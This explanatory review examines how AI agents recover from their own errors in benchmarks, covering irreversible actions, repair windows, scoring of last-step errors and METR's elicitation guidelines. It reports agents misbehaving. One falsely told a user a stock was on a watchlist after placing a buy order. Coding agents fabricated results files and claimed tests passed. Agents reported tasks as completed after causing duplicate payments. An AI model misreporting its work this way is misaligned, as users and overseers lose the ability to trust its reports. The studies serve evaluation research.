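The errors come from agents' own attempts at tasks from tau²-bench, AppWorld and BFCL, a benchmark in which a scripted user makes requests that change simulated applications. Ten open-weight models made 4,568 runs. A program replayed every run and flagged changes that departed from the task's reference solution. Such a change may still be a valid alternative, so Dokme and colleagues had an AI model pick out the doubtful cases and reviewed those individually. These errors often produce no error message. An agent that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, for example, receives an ordinary success message.

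For each error, the researchers saved a checkpoint, which contains the state of the environment immediately after the error and the history the agent could see. They also defined a correction target, the condition that must hold for the error to count as corrected. Each error then got one of three labels:

- A repair is demonstrated if the researchers executed a sequence of permitted actions from the checkpoint and reached the target.
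- A repair is proven impossible if the environment's code shows that no available operation can produce the target.
- Otherwise, it is unknown whether a repair exists.

| Benchmark | Repair demonstrated | Proven impossible | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau²-bench | 18 | 4 | 16 | 38 |
| BFCL | 19 | 11 | 7 | 37 |
| AppWorld | 20 | 0 | 34 | 54 |
| All | 57 | 15 | 57 | 129 |

The labels, like Ishmam and Marino's remaining-budget test, describe what the environment allows, not what a particular agent would do. But each label describes only whether one error can be corrected, and an agent may be able to correct an error and still be unable to complete the task.

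An unknown label means only that the researchers found neither a repair nor a proof that repair was impossible. In the later experiment, agents corrected four of the 57 errors labeled unknown. The researchers also looked for ways to complete the whole task after an error, but demonstrated one for only four of the 18 repairable tau²-bench errors. One model later recovered fully from 13 of the 18, so full recovery was possible for at least nine of the other 14.

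The impossibility proofs matched the results better. No run corrected any of the 15 errors labelled impossible to correct, although all 12 models tried each one under four conditions.

### An order that can be cancelled but not removed

One BFCL error illustrates such a proof. A user asked an agent to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function at that point, so it placed an order to buy one share at a price of 100 and told the user the stock was on the watchlist.

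The correction target requires the order book and the order counter to be as they were before the error. Placing the order raised the counter, and no operation in the trading system lowers it. The system can also mark an order as cancelled but can't remove it from the book. No sequence of actions, however long, can therefore reach the target, so neither a larger step budget nor a better agent would help.

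A looser target would change the verdict. If the order had not yet gone through, cancelling it would leave the user with no unwanted share, which is probably all the user cares about. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, distinguish restoring the earlier state from compensating for a change, which means reaching a state the user accepts as equivalent at a limited and known cost. They set three requirements for exact restoration:

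- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- The agent can write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The share order fails the second requirement. The difference between restoring and compensating can also be trivial. When Waghmare and Sufi created a table with automatically numbered rows in an SQLite database and then deleted the table, the database kept an empty internal table for the numbering. The deletion did not fully restore the earlier state, but few users would mind.

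Some researchers don't accept compensation as a way to undo an error. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, counts a duplicate payment as an error even if the agent later reverses it, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". Anyone who calls an error irreversible therefore needs to specify what would count as undoing it.

An action's name doesn't reliably show whether an agent can undo it. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. The versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested restored text in a plain text box, but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text in a rich-text editor. They also drafted labels for 536 agent tools. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible, but this share is very uncertain. When one of them reviewed a sample with AI assistance, the new ratings matched the draft for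 only 75 of 148 tools, and most of the ratings that differed were more severe.

### When the chance to repair ends

An error's repair window is the time during which the agent can still correct it. Dokme and colleagues looked for the end of this window in 30 of the BFCL runs. To establish that a particular action closed the window, they had to demonstrate a repair from the state just before the action and prove that no repair was possible from the state just after it.

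In nine runs, including the share order, the error could not be undone once the agent had made it. In 14 runs, the error could still be repaired after the agent's last call, so it became final only when the run ended. For the other seven runs, it is unknown when the error became final.

None of the windows with a known end closed between the error and the end of the run. But in the invented coding run, the window closed 17 steps after the wrong edit, when too few steps were left to recover. The BFCL analysis doesn't account for how many steps an agent has left, so it would not detect a window that closed this way.

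In some of the seven unknown runs, the error may also have been possible to undo at first but not later. Outside a simulation, this can happen without any further mistake by the agent, for example when a shop ships an order or a hotel's free cancellation period ends.

The nine errors that were immediately final could only have been prevented, so an agent should check an irreversible change before making it. The other 14 could still have been corrected after a check just before the end of the run.

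### What agents do with a repairable error

In the main experiment, models continued from the checkpoints with four levels of help:

- Unaided, the model sees only the ordinary history.
- With a notice, it also learns that an earlier action was a mistake.
- With the location, it learns which action was wrong.
- With a repair plan, it learns what the action changed, how to undo it if a verified way exists, and when to involve the user.

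Ten open-weight models ran all 129 checkpoints, and two OpenAI models ran the 75 from tau²-bench and BFCL. Each model ran once per checkpoint at each level of help, for a total of 5,760 continuations. Most continuations started from another model's history, so they mainly test whether a model can repair another model's mistake.

Dokme and colleagues count a recovery as complete if the agent corrects the error, completes the task and leaves protected data intact. In tau²-bench, which has a simulated customer, the agent must also tell the customer about the error, fulfil the customer's request, follow the company's policy and make no false claims.

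| Help | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery | All models: corrected | All models: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol performed best. With a repair plan, it recovered completely from 20 of 75 errors (27%). Only 37 of the 75 errors had a demonstrated repair, and all 20 recoveries were among them, so its recovery rate on those errors was 54%. The 27% fairly describes what happened to users' tasks, while the 54% better measures the model's ability to fix repairable errors.

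Telling models which action was the error made little difference for most of them. They could already read that action in their history, and they usually did not reverse it even when it was pointed out. Of the 57 errors with a demonstrated repair, 12 were not corrected by any model.

Deletions were especially hard to undo. In six AppWorld errors, an agent had deleted a record, and the researchers had shown how to restore each one. With a repair plan, the ten open-weight models restored the record in 2 of 60 runs. So a deletion can be permanent in practice even when the environment allows an agent to reverse it.

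When open-weight models with a plan corrected an error, they typically did so within one or two calls to the model. Finishing the task was harder. In a separate test on 18 BFCL errors, the harness corrected the error before the agent resumed. Ten models then completed 83 of 180 tasks, compared with 27 when they had a repair plan and 3 when they continued unaided. Correcting the error for the models helped considerably, but they still failed more than half of the tasks.

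### Correcting the error, finishing the task and telling the user

Dokme and colleagues score these three things separately because an agent can do any one of them without the others.

An agent can finish a task without correcting its error. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed the task's tests left the original error uncorrected, and in some of these a duplicate payment remained. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed between 14 and 18 of the 38 tau²-bench tasks at every level of help, but corrected none of the errors without a repair plan.

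An agent can also correct an error without completing a recovery. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten of the tau²-bench errors but completed no recoveries, because the customer did not get what they had asked for in any of the ten runs. For instance, an agent might correct its mistake of turning off roaming on the wrong line but never fix the line the customer called about.

Telling the user matters because the error may have left them with a false belief. In the watchlist case, removing the order would still have left the user thinking that the stock was on the list. Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of runs on the repairable tau²-bench errors, and no other model did so in more than 6%. But the agent still has to repair the error. With a repair plan, gpt-oss-20b told the customer in 61% of these runs and corrected nothing.

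The number of errors an agent can undo also depends on whether it must ask the customer first. The main score allows an agent to correct an error and tell the customer afterwards, because the correction only restores the customer's own data. In a repeated test in which GPT-6.1-sol had the location of the error, it completed 32 of 54 recoveries under this rule. If the agent had to explain the error and get the customer's agreement before correcting it, only 2 of the 54 would count.

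Corrections do not always last, so an evaluator has to check them again at the end of the run. With a repair plan, agents corrected the error in 168 runs but later undid the correction in 18 of them.

### Leaving out the last action or getting it wrong

When an agent omits the last action, the error can usually still be fixed. For the ride request, researchers could show this by restoring the app's last state, pressing "Request" and checking that the app booked a ride.

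An agent has to reverse a wrong last action before taking the right one, and it may not be able to. Recovering a misdirected payment may depend on the recipient's cooperation. If an agent sends a message to the wrong person, it may be able to delete the message but can't make the recipient forget it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

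This contrast has exceptions, because an omission can be harmful if the agent has already done something irreversible. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to cancel a flight and rebook, but gave contradictory instructions for the new booking. Agents running on seven different models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. The only missing action was the new booking, but the user had lost the old flight and there was no valid way to book another. If the agent had checked the instructions before cancelling, it could have stopped with the original reservation intact.

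Other people may also have changed the environment by the time someone repairs it. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later edit to a different paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This removed the agent's change but also erased the later edit in all four versions of the test. Merging the changes preserved the later edit, but the procedure left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line.

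The most difficult exception is a last action whose outcome is unknown. An agent may press "Pay" and receive a timeout, although the payment went through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by letting a service make a change and then dropping its confirmation. Agents that used two small Llama models and simply tried again caused a duplicate in 53% of trials. Stronger models usually check first. In Li's tests, frontier models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs when they could look up whether it had taken effect.

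Checking does not help if the request is still on its way, and in that case the same models caused duplicates in 56% of runs. Li proves that no amount of checking can rule this out. Suppose an agent requests a payment and gets a timeout. The request may be lost, or it may be delayed and go through later. Either way, the agent sees the same timeout and then a payment list without the payment.

If the request is lost, the agent can complete the task only by sending it again. Suppose it always does so within some time T. If the request is instead delayed by longer than T, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen had the request been lost, so it resends in that case too. The delayed request then arrives, and the user pays twice.

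The proof assumes that the agent doesn't know an upper limit on the delay and that the service can't recognise a repeated request. If the agent knows a limit, it can wait until it has passed before checking. A service can also solve the problem by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that lets it carry out each request at most once. When Li made keys available for every such action, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

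An evaluator who reopens a run at its last action needs to know whether the agent never took the action or took it and got no confirmation. Taking the action now is safe only in the first case, unless the service can recognise duplicates. The agent's own account is not enough to tell which case applies, since agents in Li's study reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had caused a duplicate.

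### When the right action is to stop

Sometimes the agent can do nothing to complete the task. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) match failed tool calls to the right next action. When a service is temporarily unavailable, the agent should repeat the call if that is safe. When an argument is wrong, the agent should correct it. When the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. They call this last error unrecoverable, although the agent may have done nothing wrong and may have nothing to undo.

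The researchers tested this with a coding agent that had to download data, write a results file and run tests on it. In one condition, the data service always refused access. The agent could not pass the tests honestly, so they counted a run as successful if the agent's final message reported the access problem. They ran six tasks with each of two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

In 5 of the 12 runs, the agents wrote a results file that they could only have made up. They reported the problem in 7 runs by a keyword count, but when Woo and colleagues read those seven messages, they found that one claimed the tests had passed, one only listed possible causes, and two came from runs with a made-up file.

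In another 12 runs, the software running the model added a note after the refusal saying that retrying would not help and that the agent should tell the user. In all 12, the agent reported the problem and produced no results file. The sample is small, and this mainly shows that the models could follow the instruction when given it in that form.

If the benchmark had scored only whether the tests passed, an agent that honestly reported the problem would have scored zero, the same as one that made up its data. A task score alone can even favour the worse behaviour. Sah and colleagues point out that an agent that blindly repeats an action may pass despite causing a duplicate, while one that stops safely may fail.

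In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) created training situations in which an agent had to retry a tool, switch to another or recognise that no route was left. They left the last kind out of their task-success evaluation because existing benchmarks give no credit for correctly stopping. They also did not add a reward for stopping, since it could teach agents to give up too early.

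*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for stopping when a tool has failed permanently and there is no alternative. But as Woo and colleagues describe the scoring program, an agent passes such a task if it reaches the broken tool and then calls no other tool, so an agent that stops without telling the user anything could apparently pass.

*AgentAbstain* deals with both problems. Liu, Zhang and colleagues wrote 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask a question in the other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always stops scores zero. Stopping counts only if the agent explicitly refuses or asks for clarification. In about 18% of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it did so without doing either. The best of 17 models got 59.5% of the pairs right.

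By this standard, GPT-5.4 was right to stop at the "Request" button only if there was a good reason not to book the ride and the agent either declined or asked the user what to do, and Jang and colleagues report neither.

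## How often do agents recover, and how do last-step errors distort the rate?

In *When to Intervene?*, a study of ordinary runs, agents corrected between about a third and two thirds of their errors, depending on the model and the type of task. This share, the recovery rate, depends partly on when the errors happen. An agent cannot correct an error it makes on its last step, so two agents that are equally good at correcting errors can have different recovery rates if one makes a larger share of its errors on the last step.

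### Recovery in ordinary runs

*When to Intervene?* examined 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs. Two language models independently marked possible errors, and three researchers then checked every annotation. An error counted as recovered if the agent resolved it without help before the run ended.

The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (52%). By comparison, unaided models corrected 2% when Dokme and colleagues started them just after an error, usually one made by another model. On browser and desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, the agents' recovery rate was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60.9% for Kimi K2.5 and 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a separate set of web tasks, an agent using GPT-5 recovered from 32.8% of its errors. The gap between the two Claude models was about as large on tasks where all three OSWorld agents made errors, so easier tasks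 probably don't explain it.

Agents usually recovered quickly, in a median of two steps on OSWorld tasks and three on web tasks, though the longest recovery took 78 steps. These medians leave out errors the agent might have fixed if the run had continued, so they probably understate how long recovery takes.

Recovering from errors was associated with completing the task, but only when the agent recovered from all of them. Of 727 runs that contained errors, agents completed:

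- 60.0% of those in which they recovered from every error
- 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none
- 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some but not all.

Partial recovery was no better than none. One likely reason is that a run with partial recovery contains at least two errors, while a run with no recovery may contain only one. That one error may also have been harmless, since a fifth of the runs without any recovery still succeeded. Easy tasks could also explain part of the 60.0%, because agents may both fix errors and finish more easily on them.

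The study also looked at 613 pairs of errors in which the agent had recovered from the first before making the second. Agents recovered from the second error in 76.0% of pairs when it was of the same type as the first, and in 47.5% when it was of a different type. *When to Intervene?* suggests that agents reuse a correction that worked before, but the gap could also arise because some types of error are easy to fix. An agent that corrects text it typed into the wrong field will probably correct the same mistake again, whether or not it learned anything the first time. A better test would compare how often agents recover from a repeated error with how often they recover from the first error of that type in a run.

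Agents can also be less likely to succeed after an earlier failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on GPT-4. Its attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Difficult edits are more likely to fail at first, so the lower rate doesn't establish that the failure itself made the agent worse.

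### When coding agents stop recovering

*Failure as a Process* followed errors through 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents built from seven models and three harnesses. Annotators marked three points in each run: the decisive error, the "lock-in" (after which they saw no correct recovery), and the first visible sign that something was wrong. Half of the runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, lock-in by about step 12, and a visible sign by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so these agents typically spent more than half of the run on work that didn't lead to a recovery.

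The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step. This is less than the five steps between the median step of each because the gap varied so much across runs. It was zero in 39% of runs and more than ten steps in 239 runs.

In one run, the agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2, but the command failed without an error message, and the agent built a website in the wrong folder. Annotators placed the lock-in at step 6, and the first error message appeared at step 23. The agent could probably still have moved the files into the repository at that point if it had enough steps left. The lock-in marks when the agent committed to its mistake, which may be well before repair becomes impossible.

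Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the 610 successful runs, and the median recovery took five steps. Visible signs of an error were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). But agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before lock-in.

This difference may partly reflect how much time the agents had to respond. A failed run counted only if the agent responded before lock-in, which often came immediately after the decisive error. Successful runs had no lock-in, so the agent could respond at any time.

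### Starting agents after a failure

Another way to study recovery is to let an agent take over after something has gone wrong. In Recovery-Bench, a benchmark from the AI agent company Letta, a weak model (gpt-4o-mini) first attempts command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. A different model then takes over the failed runs and tries to complete each task from the state the first model left behind (Letta, *Introducing Recovery-Bench*, 2025).

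The five models averaged 26.3% on the original benchmark and 11.2% on Recovery-Bench. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first place to third, and GPT-5, which scored 20.2% on the original tasks, came first on Recovery-Bench.

The lower average may partly reflect harder tasks, because Recovery-Bench includes only tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed. But Letta also varied how much it told the new agent about the failed attempt. Agents did best when they received only the altered files and programs, worse when they also received a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full history. This suggests that the record of a failed attempt can mislead an agent, on top of any damage the attempt did. These models are more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence of which current models recover best.

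In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran three newer GPT-5.6 models 864 times from 12 of the benchmark's failed states. They compared retrying, checking the current result, and handing the task to another agent. Even the method that had done best in an earlier trial succeeded only 1.4% to 8.3% of the time, depending on the model.

These low figures are weak evidence that the models couldn't repair the errors. In 487 of the 864 runs, the model didn't follow the experiment's protocol, and 13 others had a technical fault. Only 364 runs reached the program that checks the task, and the rest counted as failures. Counting only those 364 runs would make the success rate 2.4 times as high.

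Xu and colleagues also prove that you can't tell from a ranking of responses how often any of them works. Suppose two responses succeed with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If each is tried once, the probability that only the first succeeds is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability that only the second succeeds is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Both figures are the same if the responses succeed with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 instead. The first response therefore beats the second equally often whether it succeeds 90% of the time or 20%.

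An agent may also fail after an error because it couldn't have done the task even without the error. In *UndoBench*, Sah and colleagues therefore paired each run that contained a fault with a run of the same task without it. In the main experiment, a service made a requested change but its confirmation never reached the agent. To recover, the agent had to complete the task without making the change twice.

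Two small Llama models succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 runs without the fault and in 1,124 with it. They therefore recovered in 39.0% of all pairs, or 46.7% of the pairs in which the run without the fault succeeded. All 1,124 recoveries were in those pairs, so the two rates differ only in their denominators. The second rate is undefined for one of the 12 tasks, because the models never completed it without the fault.

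Recovery also depended heavily on when the fault occurred. Sah and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 with a harness that simply retried failed requests. The agents recovered in 78% of cases when the fault came before the service made the requested change, but in only 21% when it came afterwards. When every service could recognise a repeated request, the agents recovered from faults after the change in 97% of cases. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 12 tasks, but an agent's recovery rate clearly depends on the services it uses as well as on the agent.

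### Errors with no steps left

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors over many runs. Twenty of them come on the last step of a run, and the agent recovers from 48 of the other 80. It recovers from 48% of all errors (48/100), but from 60% of the errors that left it at least one more step (48/80).

If a share q of errors leaves the agent no steps in which to recover, and it recovers from a share p of the rest, its recovery rate over all errors is p(1 − q). In the example, q is 0.2, so an agent that corrected every error it could would still score only 80%.

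Counting last-step errors can reverse a comparison between two agents. If a second agent also makes 100 errors, but only five on the last step, and recovers from 52 of the other 95, its recovery rate over all errors is higher than the first agent's (52% versus 48%), but its rate over errors made before the last step is lower (55% versus 60%).

The recovery rate over all errors shows how many the agent left uncorrected, which matters to a user whatever the reason. The rate over errors made with at least one step left better measures the agent's ability to correct them. An agent that misses the terminal action on the last step of its budget could have avoided the error but can't repair it, so the error counts only in the first rate.

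### Longer budgets and early stopping

Leaving out last-step errors removes only part of the distortion, because an agent with one step left is less likely to recover than an agent with twenty. To estimate the effect, suppose an agent has a 30% chance of correcting an error at each step after making it, so its chance of recovering with s steps left is 1 − 0.7^s. Suppose also that errors are equally likely at every step and that the agent always uses its whole step budget.

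| Step budget | Recovered, all errors | Recovered, errors with at least one step left | Recovered within two steps, errors with at least two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 75% | 51% |
| 20 | 83% | 88% | 51% |
| 50 | 93% | 95% | 51% |

The agent is equally skilled in every row, but a longer budget raises both of the usual rates. Only the last column stays the same, because it measures recovery over the same two steps for every error. Real agents would probably gain less from a longer budget than in this model, since they tend to recover within a few steps or not at all. A longer budget can even lower the rate if a stuck agent makes new errors in the extra steps.

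Early stopping lowers the recovery rate. If the agent had a budget of 50 steps but always ended its runs at step 10, it would recover from 68% of its errors instead of 93%. Leaving out the errors at the end of these runs would be too generous, because the agent chose to give up its remaining steps. If those errors were left out, an agent could raise its rate by ending the run whenever it made an error it didn't know how to fix.

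Researchers should therefore separate errors made at the budget limit from errors after which the agent stopped on its own. If 12 of the 20 last-step errors in the first example came at the limit and 8 came at or just before an early stop, excluding only the 12 gives a recovery rate of 48/88, or 55%. The ride request was an early stop, since it ended with 42 steps left.

The environment can also end a run. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on tasks based on the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. In some tasks, the agent has to follow another character and fails immediately if it gets too far away. It then has no chance to catch up, even if most of its budget remains.

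*GTAGym* measures whether an agent is making progress again within ten decisions of its first error in a run. GPT-6-Astra recovered in 65.7% of cases, GPT-6.1-Sol in 49.3%, and the other four models in 22% to 26%. If the run ended before the ten decisions were up, the error counted as not recovered. Shooting tasks allow at most 20 decisions, so an agent had fewer than ten left to recover from any error after the tenth. Using only first errors probably makes such cases less common, since first errors tend to come early.

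An agent's recovery rate also depends on which errors it makes. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 169 phone tasks with a budget of 15 actions, and measured how often an agent returned to a valid route after leaving it. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64% of the tasks, the most of any model, but returned from 56% of its deviations, the lowest share. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B returned from 82% of its deviations and completed 17% of the tasks.

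GPT-5.6 Sol also left the route much less often (12% of its actions, compared with 33%). It may have avoided the easy mistakes that weaker models make and then correct, leaving deviations that were harder to fix. Some deviations may also have come too late to correct, because the rate includes those on the last action. We can't tell from the published figures how much each explanation contributes, but a high recovery rate doesn't mean that an agent is reliable.

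### Using the steps that were observed

If a run ends before an agent corrects an error, the agent might still have corrected it later. Statisticians call similar cases right-censored and have a method for handling them. *Clinicians' Interpretation and Preferences for Survival Data Visualisation* (2025) gives the example of a medical study that ends while a patient is still in remission, so the researchers know only that the remission lasted at least that long.

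The Kaplan–Meier method uses each case for as long as researchers observed it. Suppose that, of the 80 errors with at least one step left, the agent corrects 32 on the next step. Eight of the uncorrected runs then end, which leaves 40 errors with a second step, and the agent corrects 16 of them. The estimated share still uncorrected after two steps is (48/80) × (24/40) = 0.36, so the agent recovers within two steps in an estimated 64% of cases. Dividing the 48 corrections by all 80 errors gives only 60%, because it treats the eight runs that ended after one step as if the agent had a second step and failed to correct the error.

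*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this method to a different event, the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends its run. It treats agents that reach the 20-step limit without making such a claim as censored.

The method works for recovery only if the runs that ended would have gone on to recover about as often as the others. This is plausible when a run reaches a fixed budget, but much less so when the agent stops by itself, since it may not have noticed the error or may have given up on fixing it.

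Researchers can also give the agent the same number of steps to recover from each error. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) starts every attempt from a restored error state and applies the same step limit. It then tests whether the agent has recovered by running the remaining actions of a known correct solution from the state the agent reached. This separates whether the agent corrected the error from whether it finished the task, but it requires an environment whose state can be restored.

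### What the studies adjust for

None of the four main studies reports a recovery rate both with and without last-step errors.

| Study | What counts as recovery | How it treats errors with few or no steps left |
|---|---|---|
| *When to Intervene?* | The agent resolves the error before the run ends | Counts them as not recovered |
| *Failure as a Process* | The agent corrects the error and continues toward success | Gives no rate per error, and leaves out runs that timed out or didn't finish |
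| Letta | A new agent completes the task | Avoids the problem at the start, because the new agent begins after the failure |
| Sah and colleagues | The agent completes the task despite the fault, with no duplicate changes | Adjusts for whether the agent can do the task, but not for the steps left |

The missing adjustment matters most for *When to Intervene?*, because its main result is a rate over all errors. Agents recovered from 66 of 201 errors (32.8%) on web tasks, compared with 54.8% on OSWorld tasks. Excluding last-step errors would raise the web rate to 54.8% only if they made up about 81 of the 135 uncorrected errors. That share is so large that last-step errors probably don't explain the whole gap. They could explain part of it, because agents often end failed runs by wrongly deciding that they have finished.

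A study should report the recovery rate for all errors and for errors with at least one step left. For each error, it should also list how many steps remained in the budget, how many the agent took afterwards, and whether the agent, the budget or the environment ended the run. Readers could then calculate the rate for errors with two, five or ten steps left, and compare agents that had the same opportunity to recover.

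The study also has to define recovery, because the term can refer to different measurements. In *Recoverability Has a Law*, the "recovery rate" is the share of whole runs that succeed. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) measures how often agents recover after leaving the route a person took through a website. Its two agents recovered in about 36% and 31% of cases, although some of the departures may have been equally good ways of doing the task. The agents' overall success rates were similar to their recovery rates (38% and 36%), and the paper takes this as a sign that recovery and task completion go together. But the averages could be similar even if the runs with recoveries are not the runs that succeed, so testing this would require comparing recovery and completion within individual runs.

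## Should the reported score give credit for a near miss?

A benchmark should report a strict score, which gives no credit for a near miss, alongside the score the agent would have had if someone had supplied the missing final action. Which one matters more depends on the reader's purpose. A company choosing an agent to manage hotel bookings needs the strict score because it shows how often the agent finishes the job. The second score is more useful to a researcher testing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, who needs to know whether a model that failed lacked the skill or only stopped before the last command.

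### The argument for a strict score

In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a traveller asks a support agent to add a quiet-room preference to a hotel booking. The agent checks the reservation and tells the traveller it has added the request, but the special-requests field is still empty. The traveller discovers this at check-in.

ThinkingBox runs agents on simulated business software and checks the records they leave behind. To pass the quiet-room task, the agent must add the preference to the booking and close the support ticket with the correct resolution, by any sequence of steps. A language model judges only whether the agent warned the traveller that the room was subject to availability, because an agent can word that warning in many ways. The agent in the example fails, however well it handled the conversation.

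The argument for this rule is that finishing is part of the task. Looking up the reservation doesn't help the traveller unless the agent also updates it. This near miss may even be worse than an obvious failure, because a traveller who knew that the request had failed could have phoned the hotel.

Microsoft tested 12 models on 507 such tasks, with 20 attempts per task. On average, in 2.5% of a model's failed runs the agent looked things up but never attempted the required change, and in 77.5% it did not recover from a tool error or failed lookup. The 2.5% doesn't measure how common near misses are, because some of those agents may have had several steps left and some of the tool errors may have occurred on the last update.

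### The argument for giving credit

A strict score measures the model together with its instructions and harness, and either the instructions or the harness can cause a missed terminal action. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks and used language models to inspect the logs from four of the benchmarks. One of these, AssistantBench, tells agents not to guess, and some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, gave no answer even when they had found the right information, because they weren't sure it was sufficient. If these runs score zero, the score doesn't distinguish them from runs in which the agent found nothing.

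Evaluators can also change the harness to prompt the missing action. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, saw the effect in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It plotted the performance of several models against the amount of text they had processed, counting unfinished runs as failures. Some models' scores rose at the very end, when the harness reminded them to submit because they had nearly used up their budget. Without the reminder, these models would have scored lower despite being just as able to do the work.

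This argument doesn't cover every near miss. Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that the interface stopped the agent from updating the hotel booking. The AssistantBench case is also debatable, since a user who asks an agent not to guess may prefer no answer to an uncertain one.

### What is the score for?

To predict how an agent will perform in use, evaluators should require it to do whatever users will rely on it to do. An agent that stops at the "Request" button has failed if it was supposed to book the ride by itself, but has finished its job if the product always leaves that button for the user to press. The strict score is therefore a good predictor only to the extent that the benchmark and the product divide the work between agent and user in the same way.

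Users also care whether an agent succeeds every time. Microsoft reports three measures for this reason:

| Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks passed at least once in 20 attempts | Tasks passed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 70.0% | 13.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% |

The middle measure has an advantage over credit for near misses as an estimate of the most a model could do, because the agent completed each task counted at least once. But it misses abilities that a consistent habit hides. An agent that stops at the "Request" button in all 20 attempts passes none of them, although it may need only a line in its instructions saying it is allowed to spend money.

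Habits of this kind could be common, because failures tend to cluster in particular tasks. If GPT-5.4 had a 65% chance of success on every task, it would pass all 20 attempts on about 0.02% of tasks. It passed all 20 on 128 of the 507 tasks, and it never passed 45 others. Repeating a task therefore helps separate occasional slips from failures that will happen again.

When researchers compare models, the choice of rule matters only if it affects the models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 score almost the same on one attempt, but Kimi leads clearly on the middle measure and Opus on the last. In METR's 2025 evaluation, by contrast, excluding seven faulty tasks raised the results of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the older GPT-5 by about 28% each, so the comparison hardly changed. Near misses can easily affect models unevenly, as they did with the household agents in VIGIL.

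Any single score is too coarse for diagnosing faults. A developer needs to know whether the agent never tried the last action, tried it and got an error, or did it but didn't report it. Each fault has a different fix, and the developer can tell them apart only by reading the run's transcript alongside the final state.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

Suppose an agent in a hacking test breaks into a practice network, finds the file it has to copy, and asks for permission to copy it. Nobody answers, so the run ends and scores zero. The score would be badly misleading as evidence of safety, because anyone misusing the model could type "yes".

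METR (2024) published guidelines for tests in which evaluators want to find everything a model could do with moderate extra effort. Someone might steal the model and retrain it, or many users might try different prompts until one works. An outside evaluator may also worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail these particular tests. The guidelines divide failures into three categories:

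| Category | Meaning | METR's example | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The failure is unrelated to ability, and a small fix would remove it on nearly all tasks | The agent waits for approval before proceeding | Fix it during the test |
| Tradeoff | There is an easy fix for this task, but it may cause problems on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Fix it during the test, or try to fix it on practice tasks and accept what remains |
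| Real | There is no obvious fix | The agent forgets its goal | Try to fix it on practice tasks and accept what remains |

The hacking agent's failure is spurious under this scheme. The ride request probably is too if GPT-5.4 stopped because it wanted the user's approval.

In VIGIL, InternVL3.5-38B often completed a task and then kept moving around the house without reporting. This failure is harder to classify. METR expects spurious habits to recur in the same direction and to be obvious to a non-expert, and the missing reports meet both conditions. But they persisted when Chen and colleagues changed the prompt and the feedback. Whether the failure is spurious or real will stay unclear until someone finds a simple fix that works, such as a reminder of how many steps are left.

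Evaluators can deal with a spurious failure by fixing its cause and rerunning the task, by correcting the mistake and letting the agent continue, or by counting the run as a success. METR allows all three, but they aren't equally strong evidence. In a rerun, the agent has to do everything itself, including the final action. Evaluators should apply the fix to every run, because rerunning only the failed ones would inflate the score. Correcting a mistake in the middle of a task is useful because it lets evaluators test all the later steps. After the final action there are no later steps to test, so correcting it is nearly the same as counting the run as a success.

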